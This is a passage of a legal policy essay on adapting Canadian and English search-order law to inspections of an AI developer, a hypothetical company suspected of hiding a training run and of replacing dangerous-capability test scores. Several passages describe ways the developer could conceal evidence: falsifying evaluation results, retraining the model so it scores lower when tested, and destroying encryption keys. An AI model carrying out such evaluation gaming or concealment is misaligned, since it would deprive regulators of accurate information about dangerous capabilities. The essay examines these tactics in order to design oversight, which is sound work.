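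These penalties discourage dishonesty, but they can't make an applicant disclose facts it doesn't know. Larkfield's staff may have replaced the scores because a fault in the testing program had spoiled the original results. Larkfield's lawyer would quickly tell a judge this, but a regulator might never think of it. Canada and Britain already use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for people excluded from secret immigration hearings. A similar lawyer, with a technical adviser, could argue for the absent developer without warning it of the inspection.

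### The Lackman case

Adam Lackman ran TVAddons, a website that offered add-ons for Kodi, a free media player. Some add-ons led users to lawful video and others to pirated television. A group of Canadian broadcasters and television distributors sued him for copyright infringement. On 9 June 2017 Mr Justice LeBlanc of the Federal Court granted them a search order and an interim injunction without notice to Lackman. The search order let their lawyers search Lackman's home, copy his documents and devices, and question him about where information was and who else had worked on the site. The injunction let a computer expert take control of the website and disable it.

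Lackman was questioned on 12 June from 2.40 pm until about midnight, with breaks. The broadcasters' lawyers gave him the names of 30 people who might run similar sites and asked what he knew about them. Bell, who reviewed the order later that month, thought this was the worst part of the search and called it "a hunt for further evidence". He also read the transcript of the first hearing. LeBlanc had asked the broadcasters' lawyer whether they really wanted to "neutralize the guy", and the lawyer had replied, "Yeah, completely". Bell concluded that preserving evidence was only part of the purpose and cancelled the order.

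Bell also thought the case for infringement was weaker than it had looked to LeBlanc. Lackman argued that his site only helped people find what was already on the internet, as Google does, and Canadian copyright law protects someone who only provides the means of communication. Bell said that, with Lackman in the courtroom, the broadcasters had shown no more than a serious issue to be tried.

De Montigny (2018), writing for a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal, reversed Bell's decision. Bell had calculated from the broadcasters' evidence that they objected to just over 1 per cent of the site's 1,500 or so add-ons. But the only add-ons tested were 12 of the 22 that the site featured, and the broadcasters' expert found that all 12 infringed copyright. De Montigny also rejected the comparison with Google, because the site promoted the featured add-ons, which took users straight to pirated programmes.

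Judges could make the same mistake about a developer's projects. If experts examined three of Larkfield's 200 training projects and found that the company had misreported all three, a judge would be wrong to conclude that it had misreported only 1.5 per cent of the 200. The case also shows that judges can err even after hearing both sides. If the appeal court was right, LeBlanc judged the strength of the claim correctly without hearing Lackman, and Bell misjudged it partly because Lackman was persuasive.

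### Preserving evidence and fishing for it

Lawyers call a search a fishing expedition when its purpose is to find out whether a claim exists. *Anton Piller Orders*, by the Canadian law firm Lerners, explains that the conditions for an order exist to prevent such searches. At Larkfield, asking for the password to the storage account that holds the two projects' logs would help preserve evidence, but asking which other models the company had failed to report would be a fishing expedition.

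De Montigny did not reject this distinction, but found that most of the questions to Lackman were about passwords or the location of known evidence, and that a few were objectionable. The question about other people was permissible because LeBlanc's order had expressly authorised the lawyers to ask who was involved in TVAddons or any similar software. Lackman had his own lawyer with him, and the independent solicitor supervising the search had told him he could refuse to answer questions outside the order.

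This approach gives searchers a clear rule, which is that they may ask what the order permits. But the judge then makes the important decision at a hearing where nobody speaks for the defendant. A regulator's lawyers would naturally draft an order that allowed questions to Larkfield about "any similar model", and a busy judge might not notice how much those words covered.

The appeal court also considered what happened after the order was granted. During the search, Lackman had hidden evidence and lied to the independent solicitor about where it was, and someone later returned it anonymously. De Montigny thought that this, together with Lackman's history of piracy, supported the broadcasters' fear that evidence would disappear. Considering later events was reasonable in Lackman's case, but a regulator might apply with weak evidence and hope that the search would justify the application. A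 statute could prevent this by requiring the reviewing judge to assess the strength of the case using only what the regulator knew when it applied.

De Montigny found that the broadcasters had good reason to want the website shut down, since Lackman's associates could otherwise have moved or reactivated it. He also noted that the shutdown came under the injunction, not the search order. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Draft Model Order for Seizure and Safekeeping of Evidence* is likewise limited to searches for evidence and does not cover orders that add other remedies. A regulator that wanted to stop Larkfield from offering a dangerous model should also have to justify that separately from the search.

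### Documents, electricity and a random choice

The strength of a case against Larkfield would depend heavily on how the regulator came to suspect it. So far the engineer has two messages that seem to concern the altered scores, and nothing in writing about the computation. A judge might well decide that isn't enough. But suppose the engineer also brings invoices from the two cloud providers, each showing 40,000 processors running for 50 days. If each processor carried out 400 trillion useful operations a second, each project used about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. With a legal threshold of 10²⁶, Larkfield would not have to report either project if they were separate, but together they used nearly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

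The regulator would still need evidence that both projects trained the same model. A message telling staff to start the second project from the last checkpoint of the first would probably be enough. Larkfield might have a good answer, but if it didn't, the regulator would probably win, so a judge could find a strong prima facie case in the ordinary way.

Without the engineer, the regulator would know only that a data centre where Larkfield rents computers drew an extra 50 megawatts for three months last winter. If each processor uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, that would run about 36,000 processors, enough for a very large training project. But the processors may have been answering customers' questions, or working for another company that rents space in the same building. Training usually draws power more evenly over the day than a service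 that people use less at night, so the pattern might help a little, but it could not show whose model it was or whether two projects were really one.

Police have relied on electricity use before. In *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted evidence from a device that a power company had attached to a house's supply at the request of Calgary police. The pattern of use suggested that someone was growing cannabis. Police combined it with their observations at the house to get a warrant, which required only reasonable grounds. Electricity use alone would be much weaker evidence against Larkfield, and the standard for a search order is higher. Such evidence might justify asking the data centre's owner who had rented the machines, though the owner might then tell Larkfield.

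The better a developer hides its work, the more likely a regulator is to have only indirect evidence of this sort. A rule that requires a strong prima facie case therefore depends heavily on insiders. The rule worked in 1975 because two managers at Piller's agent were willing to talk. A developer with a loyal staff, or one that told only three people what the second project was for, might never face a search.

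If the regulator simply picks Larkfield from a list of developers, it has no case against Larkfield, and better paperwork could not satisfy the condition. The nearest thing in Canadian practice is the "rolling" order, which Berryman describes as an invention of the Federal Court. A brand owner that faces widespread counterfeiting by unknown people obtains one order that it can use across the country. Courts have sometimes renewed these orders for years and added hundreds of defendants. But a rolling order is still aimed at people who infringe the owner's rights, even if the judge does not know their names, and it does not let the owner search an honest shopkeeper.

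### Why a regulator might not need suspicion

Supporters of random inspections can reply that an inspection shouldn't require a strong case beforehand. Food inspectors visit restaurants they have no reason to suspect, partly to find dirty kitchens and partly so that every owner knows a visit is possible. International nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to uranium enrichment plants for similar reasons, and under a common arrangement the operator must let them into the centrifuge halls within two hours.

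The argument rests on deterrence. Suppose inspectors visit one developer in ten each year and would find a hidden training run half the time. With a penalty of 200 million dollars, a developer that hides a run would lose an average of 10 million dollars a year (0.1 × 0.5 × 200 million). If hiding the run saves less than that, the developer is better off reporting it. Because these inspections don't require a tip, employees' loyalty to the developer doesn't make one less likely.

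Random visits also protect informants. If the regulator inspects only when it has strong evidence, Larkfield will know as soon as the inspectors arrive that somebody has talked, and only a few people could have. If the regulator also inspects companies chosen at random, the engineer's former managers will be less sure that anyone talked.

This seems a good reason to have some inspections without suspicion, but not to give the inspectors the powers of a search order. A restaurant inspector checks the refrigerators but doesn't copy the owner's emails. A random inspection of an AI developer could be similarly narrow. Officials might compare its list of training projects with its invoices for computing, and ask to see the logs for a few of them. If the figures did not match, the regulator could use the discrepancy to apply for a full search. To prevent a government from punishing its critics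 with "random" visits, the regulator would also need to choose companies by lottery or by a published formula, as American courts require of workplace inspectors who have no specific evidence.

### Whose harm counts

Ormrod and Binnie both required very serious damage to the applicant, potential or actual. Piller met this condition easily, but the bank that bought access to Larkfield's model might find it harder. It could claim as damage the money it had paid and the cost of switching to another model, but for a large bank that might be only an inconvenience. The greater danger is that somebody will use the model to break into a hospital or a power company. The possible victims do not know that they are at risk, and perhaps nobody has attacked them yet.

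The word "potential" lets an applicant rely on damage that has not happened yet, but the damage must still be to the applicant. The common law does allow some claims on behalf of the public. An attorney general can ask for an injunction against a public nuisance, or against someone who persistently breaks a statute, without having suffered any loss. In principle, a search order could preserve the evidence for such a claim.

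A court would then have to decide how to measure the harm. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1994), a dispute over tobacco advertising, the Supreme Court of Canada said that in cases about suspending a law, courts should nearly always accept that there would be harm to the public interest if a public authority had a duty to protect that interest and had acted under it. If judges applied the same reasoning to search orders, a regulator would nearly always satisfy the second condition, whatever the developer had done. A developer that filed a form two days late could face the same search as one that had concealed a dangerous model.

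The condition should therefore stay, but it should concern harm to the public rather than to the applicant. A regulator could have to show that the suspected breach, if it happened, exposed people to serious harm or hid information that officials needed to judge the danger. The judge would have to apply this test to each allegation separately, because strong proof of a minor breach should not be enough to justify a search for evidence of a grave one. The invoices would give the regulator strong evidence that Larkfield had failed to report its training, a breach that might be harmless in itself. The altered scores are far more worrying, but the evidence for them is still the engineer's word and two ambiguous messages.

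### Two public bodies in British Columbia

Governments have obtained search orders, but not necessarily to protect the public. Tysoe (2009), in *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Malik*, describes how the province came to search the homes and offices of a family to which it had lent money. Ripudaman Singh Malik faced charges over the 1985 Air India bombing, and the province paid for his defence on the understanding that he would transfer his assets to it, which he never did. In 2003 a judge refused his request for further public funding and found that his family had tried to make him look insolvent. He was acquitted in 2005 and did not repay the money.

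Canadian Lawyer (2011) reported that in October 2007 the province sued the family for debt, breach of contract, conspiracy and fraud. On the same day, without notice, it obtained a search order covering the family home, the son's law office and the office of a family company. The province's appeal court later cancelled the order because it thought the judge should not have relied on most of the 2003 findings.

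The Supreme Court of Canada restored it. According to the summary in the court's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2011), the province came to court as "an ordinary civil litigant" with no special privilege. The province satisfied the harm condition because it was claiming more than $5.2 million from a debtor who appeared to have a history of evading payment. This was public money, but a private lender could have made the same claim. The decision would help a government that had bought Larkfield's model for its tax office because of the altered scores, but it would do much less for a safety regulator that had not bought anything.

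*Malik* is more useful on the first condition. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge hearing only one side may consider the findings of an earlier case if it involved the same parties and similar or related issues. The weight of those findings depends on the circumstances, including whether the person had a fair chance to contest them. This eases the main problem with a one-sided hearing, because the earlier judge heard both sides. If a court had already found that Larkfield concealed a training run, a regulator could use that finding in its next application. Larkfield could still challenge the finding afterwards. The Maliks had that opportunity but produced no evidence about the central transactions in the case.

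*Director of Civil Forfeiture v. Angel Acres* is closer to what an AI regulator would want. In November 2007, the court granted a provincial official, the Director of Civil Forfeiture, an order over a Hells Angels clubhouse in Nanaimo (Smith, 2007). The Director was suing under a claim created by British Columbia's legislature, not over a debt or an injury. That claim lets the province ask a court to take property that is the proceeds or an instrument of unlawful activity.

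Although this was an interim preservation order under the Civil Forfeiture Act and not an ordinary Anton Piller order, Smith added protections that the Supreme Court had recommended for Anton Piller orders the year before. Alexi's *What are the terms of a sealing order?* reproduces her explanation that court-ordered actions of this kind are "akin to a private search warrant". Despite its name, the order did more than preserve property, since the province seized the clubhouse the next day. The defendants could apply to set the order aside on two days' notice.

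The Director also had less to prove than Malik's creditors did. The Act requires only a serious question to be tried about whether the property is the proceeds or an instrument of unlawful activity, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia explained in *Director of Civil Forfeiture v. Hobbs* (2019). The legislature had kept the element of surprise, lowered the standard of proof and left the judge to add the safeguards. An AI statute could adopt the idea of a public claim without the low standard.

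The harm in *Angel Acres* was to the public, and part of it lay in the future. When another judge upheld the order, a provincial minister welcomed the judge's reference to the public interest in preventing conditions that could favour future crimes, according to a newspaper report in the Media Awareness Project's *Province Wins Battle Over Bikers' Clubhouse*. A later ruling struck down the part of the Act about likely future use, as the Georgia Straight's *In Hells Angels case, B.C. judge rules that province can't seize property* describes. The province won on appeal in February 2023 and changed the locks that April, more than fifteen years after the dispute began, as Nanaimo News Now's *Locks changed as Nanaimo Hells Angels clubhouse officially seized* reported. A regulator that wanted to search Larkfield because of what its model might do could expect a similar argument, so relying on a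 breach that had already happened would be safer.

### Paying for a mistaken search

An applicant gives the court an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate the searched party if ordered to. The court can later assess that party's loss and order the applicant to pay. The Supreme Court of Canada recommended that courts require an undertaking, security or both except in unusual circumstances, and let the defendant return to court to contest the amount of the security. In *Lackman*, the broadcasters had deposited 50,000 dollars.

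English courts are less likely to require an undertaking from a public authority that is enforcing the law. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1974), the government wanted an injunction to make a drug company obey an order that capped the prices of Librium and Valium. The House of Lords did not require an undertaking because the government was enforcing the law. It said that a government asserting its own property rights should normally give the same undertaking as anybody else. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), where a bank wanted the financial regulator to cover losses that a freezing order might cause to third parties. The court thought that a public body with a duty to act and limited funds should not ordinarily have to risk those funds in this way.

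Both cases concerned injunctions, so they do not settle the question for searches. In Canada, *Malik* suggests that a province suing for its own money should give an undertaking like any other litigant. It is less clear whether a regulator enforcing safety rules would count as an unusual circumstance. In the United States, the federal government does not have to give security for an injunction.

The sums could be far larger for an AI developer than for Lackman. Suppose a search stopped a cluster of 100,000 processors that each rent for 2 dollars an hour. The loss would be 200,000 dollars an hour, or 4.8 million dollars a day. The 2 dollars is an assumption, since rental prices vary with the type of processor and the length of the contract, and the loss changes in proportion to the price.

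| Price per processor-hour | One hour | One day | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | $2.4 million | $33.6 million |
| $2 | $200,000 | $4.8 million | $67.2 million |
| $4 | $400,000 | $9.6 million | $134.4 million |

An order made without notice generally lasts fourteen days in Canada's Federal Court. At 2 dollars an hour, the broadcasters' deposit would have covered fifteen minutes. The table also leaves out the cost of releasing a model late and any claims from customers. On the other hand, it treats the processors as idle, though Larkfield might be able to give some of them other work.

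Few private applicants could promise to cover such losses, and a small company with a good claim might have to abandon it. A regulator that gave no undertaking, by contrast, could stop the cluster at no cost to itself and might be slow to restart it. Most searches should not require a shutdown, because experts can copy old logs and saved checkpoints while the processors keep running. A judge could forbid a shutdown unless the regulator explained why it needed one, and could limit any shutdown to a few hours.

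A legislature could also divide the risk. The state might pay for damage its searchers carelessly caused, such as a corrupted checkpoint or a shutdown that lasted longer than the judge allowed, but not merely because a reasonable suspicion turned out to be wrong. Larkfield would then bear some of the cost of an honest mistake, as people do when police search their homes under a valid warrant and find nothing.

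## Possession of evidence and a real possibility of destruction

A regulator with a strong case against Larkfield could still pursue it openly, through a lawsuit or a formal request for records, so an applicant for a search order has to explain why that would fail. Under Ormrod's last condition, which the Supreme Court of Canada later divided in two, the applicant must prove that the defendant has incriminating material and that there is a real possibility the defendant will destroy it after learning of the application.

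The argument for acting without notice has four premises: the developer holds the evidence, the developer has a reason to destroy it, the destruction could happen before a hearing or a deadline, and no milder order would prevent it. A court that accepts all four has good reason to act without notice, but each is open to dispute.

### Four premises and their weak points

The engineer left Larkfield three months ago, and the company may have deleted the logs since then for ordinary reasons. If inspectors arrive without warning and the logs no longer exist, they will have disrupted the business for nothing. A regulator could reduce this risk by finding more recent evidence, such as a current bill for the storage account where the engineer last saw the logs. The Canadian test requires "convincing evidence" of possession but only a "real possibility" of destruction, so an applicant needs stronger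 proof that the company has the evidence than that it might destroy it.

Larkfield also has strong reasons not to destroy anything. Destroying evidence can be a crime, and a court that finds out may assume the missing records were damaging. In a large company, destroying evidence would often take several people, any of whom might talk. But managers' interests can differ from the company's. Whoever had the scores replaced might face prosecution if the originals came to light, while shareholders would bear most of the cost of a failed cover-up. A company's good reputation is only limited reassurance. Staff at Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shredded papers about their client Enron in the autumn of 2001, as an official investigation approached. The US Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then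 the firm had almost ceased to exist.

A file can be deleted in seconds, but deleting every copy may take weeks because copies survive in backups and on laptops. Many systems also record who deleted what. This is a good objection when the evidence concerns a large project that hundreds of people worked on. It is weaker when a few messages or one set of test results would decide the matter. A manager at Larkfield would need to remove only the records that link the scores to a particular version of the model.

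The hardest premise to defend is that a milder order would fail. The alternative is a preservation order, which requires a party to keep specified material intact but allows no entry or search. A search order also depends on the defendant's cooperation, and managers who would obey an order to open the door might be expected to obey an order to keep their files. The best answer is that disobeying a search order is much easier to detect. A company that refuses entry does so in front of a lawyer who will tell the court, while a manager who quietly deletes a message may never be caught. Surprise is therefore most useful against people who would break a court order if they thought nobody would know.

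### A belief based on human nature

In 1997 Adobe and Microsoft wanted to search McArthur Thompson, an advertising firm in Halifax, Nova Scotia, with about 15 employees. A man who had worked there told them that it was using unlicensed copies of their programs. He swore that there was a strong possibility the firm and its associates would erase the copies if they received notice. A Microsoft lawyer added that anyone could alter computer records in seconds, and that in her experience the risk was high. A judge of Canada's Federal Court granted the search order.

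Richard (1999), in *Adobe Systems Inc. v. KLJ Computer Solutions Inc*, reviewed the search order after the firm objected. By then the firm's lawyer had cross-examined the informant, who admitted that he did not necessarily believe either of the two owners would destroy evidence. He said he had based his sworn opinion on "my observation of human nature", which he had observed "just in general".

Richard, a judge of the same court, found that the software companies had not made sufficient inquiries. Three months had passed between the informant's first report and his affidavit, so there had been no hurry. In that time the companies had only looked the firm up in the corporate register, which showed that it dated from 1981 and was in good standing. They had not checked the informant's references, some of which were misleading, or asked about the firm's reputation, which was good. Richard accepted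 that they would have had to ask discreetly to keep the search secret.

Binnie later criticised the case without mentioning that Richard upheld the order. After the search, the firm bought licences for the programs it wanted and deleted the other unlicensed copies, although the order forbade it to destroy them. Richard thought the firm could hardly oppose an order to preserve evidence after destroying that evidence.

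This reasoning is doubtful. The searchers had already listed the programs on every computer and saved the lists on floppy disks, so the firm knew that the other side had a record. Its decision to delete the software after that is weak evidence of what it would have done with a warning and no search. An honest firm might also delete unlicensed software to stop breaking the law. Richard answered that the firm had infringed copyright by copying the programs, whether or not it kept using them, and that it could have asked the court to relax the order. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If Larkfield deleted its model because it seemed too dangerous to keep, the managers might believe they were protecting the public, but they would also be destroying the main evidence.

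Adobe was less successful in California in the same year. K&L Gates' *Court Denies Ex Parte Order to Preserve Electronic Evidence* reports that Adobe and other software makers sued a company called South Sun and asked a federal court for a preservation order without notice. The court refused because a defendant who receives notice can erase disks, shred documents or coach witnesses in any civil case, from technology disputes to small claims. The plaintiffs needed specific facts showing that this defendant was likely to do so.

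That is the better rule for deciding whether to search an AI developer. Nearly all of a developer's records are easy to delete, so if ease of deletion were enough, a court could order a search of any developer at any time. The rule was strict for a preservation order, though, since South Sun would have lost little by leaving its computers as they were. A court could reasonably require less proof for a less intrusive order.

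### Proof from dishonest conduct

Applicants can rarely prove that a defendant plans to destroy evidence. Richard explained that they therefore point to the defendant's dishonesty and to how easily the material could disappear, and ask the court to infer that the defendant may destroy it. Canadian courts have readily drawn this inference about people who sell counterfeits at flea markets, street stalls and concerts, because these sellers tend to flee and to warn one another. In an earlier case, the defendants had made and distributed pirated video games in what Richard called a "fly-by-night" operation. Nobody claimed that the Halifax advertising firm was that kind of business.

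In *Dunlop v Staravia* (1982), the English Court of Appeal said that when defendants were clearly engaged in "nefarious activity" that suggested they could not be trusted, courts had come to infer customarily that evidence would probably disappear. But in *Booker McConnell v Plascow* (1985), Lord Justice Dillon distinguished a real possibility of destruction from the "extravagant fears" of people who complain that somebody has taken their secrets or copied their work. In *Lock v Beswick*, the judge said the defendants could not be compared with video pirates, because they were former employees with families and mortgages who had openly set up in competition.

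An allegation of wrongdoing is therefore not enough if the wrongdoing involved no deceit. The Ontario Bar Association's *Catalyst Partners Inc. v. Meridian Packaging Ltd* (2007) summarises a successful Alberta appeal against a search order whose applicant had not shown deliberately dishonest conduct.

On this approach, although the altered test scores are weaker proof of a breach than the unreported training run, they matter more to the risk of destruction. A company can fail to report a run because its lawyers misread the rules, and it may have used two cloud providers because neither had enough processors free. Replacing test results with those of another model is much harder to explain innocently, and someone who has falsified a record to mislead its readers may well do it again.

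The engineer's two ambiguous messages would then have to support both the breach and the risk of destruction, and a judge who doubted them would have little other evidence of either. The regulator should look for separate evidence of concealment, such as a false answer to a customer who asked about the tests, or an instruction to staff to discuss the project only by telephone.

### How each kind of AI record could disappear

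Larkfield is unlikely to destroy the finished model. The invoices show that the two projects used 96 million processor-hours in all, so repeating the training at 2 dollars an hour would cost 192 million dollars.

The company could still move or alter the weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send to another country in about 27 minutes. Further training could make the model worse at breaking into networks, or teach it to refuse to try. Experts who tested it afterwards might get scores as low as the ones in the altered records. Developers often do this kind of training for good reasons, so it might not look suspicious.

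An old checkpoint is at much greater risk of being destroyed. It loses most of its commercial value once training ends, and deleting it would look like routine cleanup, but at Larkfield it could prove where the milder scores came from.

Evaluation records are at risk for a similar reason. A manager who had no time to forge the stored test answers could delete them and keep the report. Training logs are just as easy to delete, but deleting them would achieve less because the cloud providers have their own records of how many processors Larkfield rented and for how long.

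Some evidence exists only while a system is running. In *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Sharman License Holdings Ltd* (2004), the people behind Kazaa, a file-sharing service, asked the Federal Court of Australia to cancel search orders that record companies had obtained against them. They argued that the record companies had not disclosed facts about similar litigation in the United States. The judge distinguished "static" records, which show how a system is built, from "dynamic" records of the system in operation, and kept the orders in force. A developer's code and saved weights are static in this sense, while the contents of its processors' memory during training are dynamic, and the company would lose them in the ordinary course of work. This is a good argument for a surprise inspection if the suspected training is still going on, but Larkfield's training finished last winter.

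Other evidence disappears unless someone intervenes, because many companies set messages and system logs to expire after a fixed time to save storage or protect privacy. In 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in California, found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in a lawsuit over its app store. Many of the chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after its duty to preserve evidence began. No inspector could recover messages already deleted this way. For messages that still exist, speed may matter more than secrecy, and the order must tell the company to switch off automatic deletion.

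A manager could also make the data unreadable without deleting it. Cloud storage is usually encrypted, and the key needed to read it is typically only 32 bytes long. Destroying every copy of the key in effect destroys the data, even thousands of terabytes of it, and a manager could do this from home while inspectors were in the office. Amazon's key service makes customers wait at least seven days before a key is deleted, but customers who supplied their own key material can remove it at once. An order requiring Larkfield to keep its logs and checkpoints should therefore also name the keys.

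### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what the chatbot has told its users, as evidence that it reproduces their articles. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. Nearly four months later OpenAI still had not said whether it would. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

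Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI had previously kept temporary chats, and outputs it sent to paying customers' programs, for 30 days. A temporary chat from the day of the January hearing would therefore have expired in late February, almost 12 weeks before the order.

In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little, because it was already keeping tens of billions of others. Wang replied on 16 May with an example from the January hearing. Suppose a user had found a way to read the Times through ChatGPT without paying, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. The deleted chats might then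 contain more infringement than the ones OpenAI kept, and a sample that left them out would be misleading.

Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. This inference resembles the Halifax informant's observation of human nature, but it was more acceptable here because OpenAI had a chance to answer it and nobody was asking to enter a building.

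Law360's *OpenAI* reports that on 16 May the president of a company called Spark Innovations asked to join the case to oppose the order. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 27 May Wang tried to reassure users, repeating that the data would not become public and saying that the order was "not forever". A preservation order is milder than a search from the company's point of view, but this one affected far more people than a search of OpenAI's offices would have.

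OpenAI and the publishers later agreed that, from 26 September 2025, OpenAI would no longer have to save new data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep what it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that this requirement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI would still preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI complained that the newspaper still wanted it to keep a set of user data from April to September.

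Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The logs came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, so it is unclear whether saving everybody's deleted chats for four and a half months helped the publishers' case much. An order against Larkfield could avoid most of this trouble by excluding customers' conversations, which would contain little evidence of how it trained or tested the model.

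### Accidents, and the instruction to X

A company can also lose evidence by accident while it is cooperating. Earlier in the same litigation, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on virtual machines it supplied. On 14 November 2024, its engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and many of the file names. The publishers' lawyers told the court that about a week of work was lost, but said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested, and denied that any files were missing.

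The experts could repeat their searches because OpenAI still had the training data. A similar mistake at Larkfield might destroy the only copy of a checkpoint. A preservation order would make the company liable for such a mistake but would not prevent it. This is a reason to add an imaging order, which would let an expert make complete copies.

Public authorities also tell companies to keep records. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission instructed the social network X to retain all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The instruction extended an earlier one about X's algorithms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January.

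That law also lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, but the Commission chose to announce the retention instruction publicly. Surprise would have gained it little by then, because the images had spread widely online and X knew that regulators were interested. The instruction's weakness was that X itself had to carry it out. French prosecutors, running a separate criminal inquiry, had police search X's Paris offices on 3 February.

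### Which of Larkfield's records would justify surprise

| Record | Main danger | Suitable order |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Someone moves or retrains them | Preservation order that also forbids changes to the saved version |
| Training logs | Deletion or automatic expiry | Preservation order, including the encryption keys |
| Original test answers and scores | Deliberate deletion | Search without notice |
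| The earlier checkpoint | Deletion that looks routine | Search without notice |
| Managers' messages about the scores | Deliberate deletion or automatic expiry | Search without notice |
| Customers' conversations | Automatic expiry | None |

The unreported training would not justify a surprise search by itself. The regulator already has the invoices, and Larkfield cannot delete the providers' records of what it rented. If Larkfield's logs went missing after a preservation order, a court could hold that against Larkfield and would still know roughly what happened from those records.

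The test results, by contrast, take up little space, nobody outside the company is known to have a copy, and the people who control them may have falsified them. This would satisfy the condition if the judge found the engineer's two messages persuasive and the engineer could say where the original answers were and when they were last there. Without that location and date, the regulator would be asking to search for something Larkfield may have deleted last winter.

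The regulator should serve the preservation order and the search order at the same moment. If it served the preservation order on Monday and came to search on Wednesday, the managers would have two days to delete the test results. An earlier request for information would also warn them. However, if Larkfield had answered such a request with the false scores, the regulator would have much better proof that its managers were willing to deceive an official.

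## The independent supervising solicitor and the conduct of the search

The court appoints an independent supervising solicitor to oversee the search and report on it, because the judge who grants the order does not attend. *Celanese*, the industrial espionage case in which Binnie set out Canada's four conditions, is mainly about how a supervised search can still go wrong. Reputable firms acted for both sides and a senior lawyer supervised the search, but the applicant's lawyers ended up with documents they had no right to see.

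### The sealed envelope

Celanese made vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical, at a plant in Edmonton. It decided to demolish the plant rather than sell it, and took precautions to stop anyone learning its methods during the demolition. In April 2003 it discovered that Canadian Bearings and others had got onto the site and seemed to be copying its equipment and processes. Celanese sued, alleging that they were using its technology to build a plant in Iran.

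On 19 June Mr Justice Nordheimer, an Ontario judge, granted a search order. Neither the draft put before him nor the order he made dealt with privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with one's lawyer from an opponent or an authority. The accounting firm BDO Hayes Smith carried out the search over the next two days while two police officers looked on. The supervising solicitor, Bernard Eastman, explained the order to an executive and gave him an hour to get legal advice. Canadian Bearings' lawyers, from Borden Ladner Gervais, arrived soon afterwards.

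The search took 18 hours, in conditions that Binnie called "mildly chaotic". The accountants often copied whole folders without looking at the documents in them. They asked Borden Ladner Gervais to help identify privileged files, but its lawyers later complained that they had not had enough time. The order required a complete list of everything taken, but nobody made one. About 1,400 electronic documents went onto a portable hard drive and CDs, which the searchers sealed in a plastic envelope. Eastman and a lawyer from Borden Ladner Gervais initialled the seal, and the accountants took the envelope away.

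On 23 June lawyers from Celanese's Canadian firm, Cassels Brock, and its American firm, Kasowitz, went to the accountants' office. The Cassels Brock lawyer telephoned Eastman, apparently concluded that there was no agreement to consult the other side, opened the envelope and had the contents copied. He later admitted reading a few dozen emails in full. At Kasowitz's Houston office, Todd Colvard had to sort the documents into four groups: relevant, irrelevant, proprietary and "hot". He noticed that some emails were to or from Borden Ladner Gervais and put them in a fifth folder for privileged material, but later found more among the documents he had filed as relevant.

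In July Borden Ladner Gervais sent a list of about 82 privileged documents, asked for them back and asked who had seen them. Cassels Brock and Kasowitz deleted the documents instead. By then, 18 people at Cassels Brock and 12 lawyers at Kasowitz had been able to open them for two or three weeks. Deletion stopped anyone from reading them again, but Canadian Bearings still did not know what its opponents had learned.

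### Who has to prove the harm

Canadian Bearings asked the courts to remove both law firms from the case. Nordheimer refused, partly because Canadian Bearings had not filed evidence of what the documents contained and why they mattered. A second court removed the firms, but Ontario's Court of Appeal set that decision aside, holding that the company had to show a real risk that the other side would use the information against it.

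The Supreme Court of Canada reversed the burden of proof, so lawyers who obtain privileged information through a search order must show that there is no real risk of its being used against the defendant. Binnie's first reason was that Celanese's lawyers knew what they had looked at and Canadian Bearings did not, so Canadian Bearings would have had to reveal its secrets to the people it wanted to keep them from in order to prove harm. He also thought the rule would encourage searchers to take more care. Finally, it seemed unfair to him to subject a company to a surprise search and then make it fix a problem caused by the searchers' carelessness.

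Celanese objected that it could not prove what its lawyers had not learned. Binnie replied that this was their own fault. After a properly conducted search, the lawyers should be able to show with some precision what they seized, what they read, who read it and what they did to contain any leak. Even without a list from the day of the search, both sides could have made one from the sealed envelope in the following days. There was no hurry, because the evidence was already safe.

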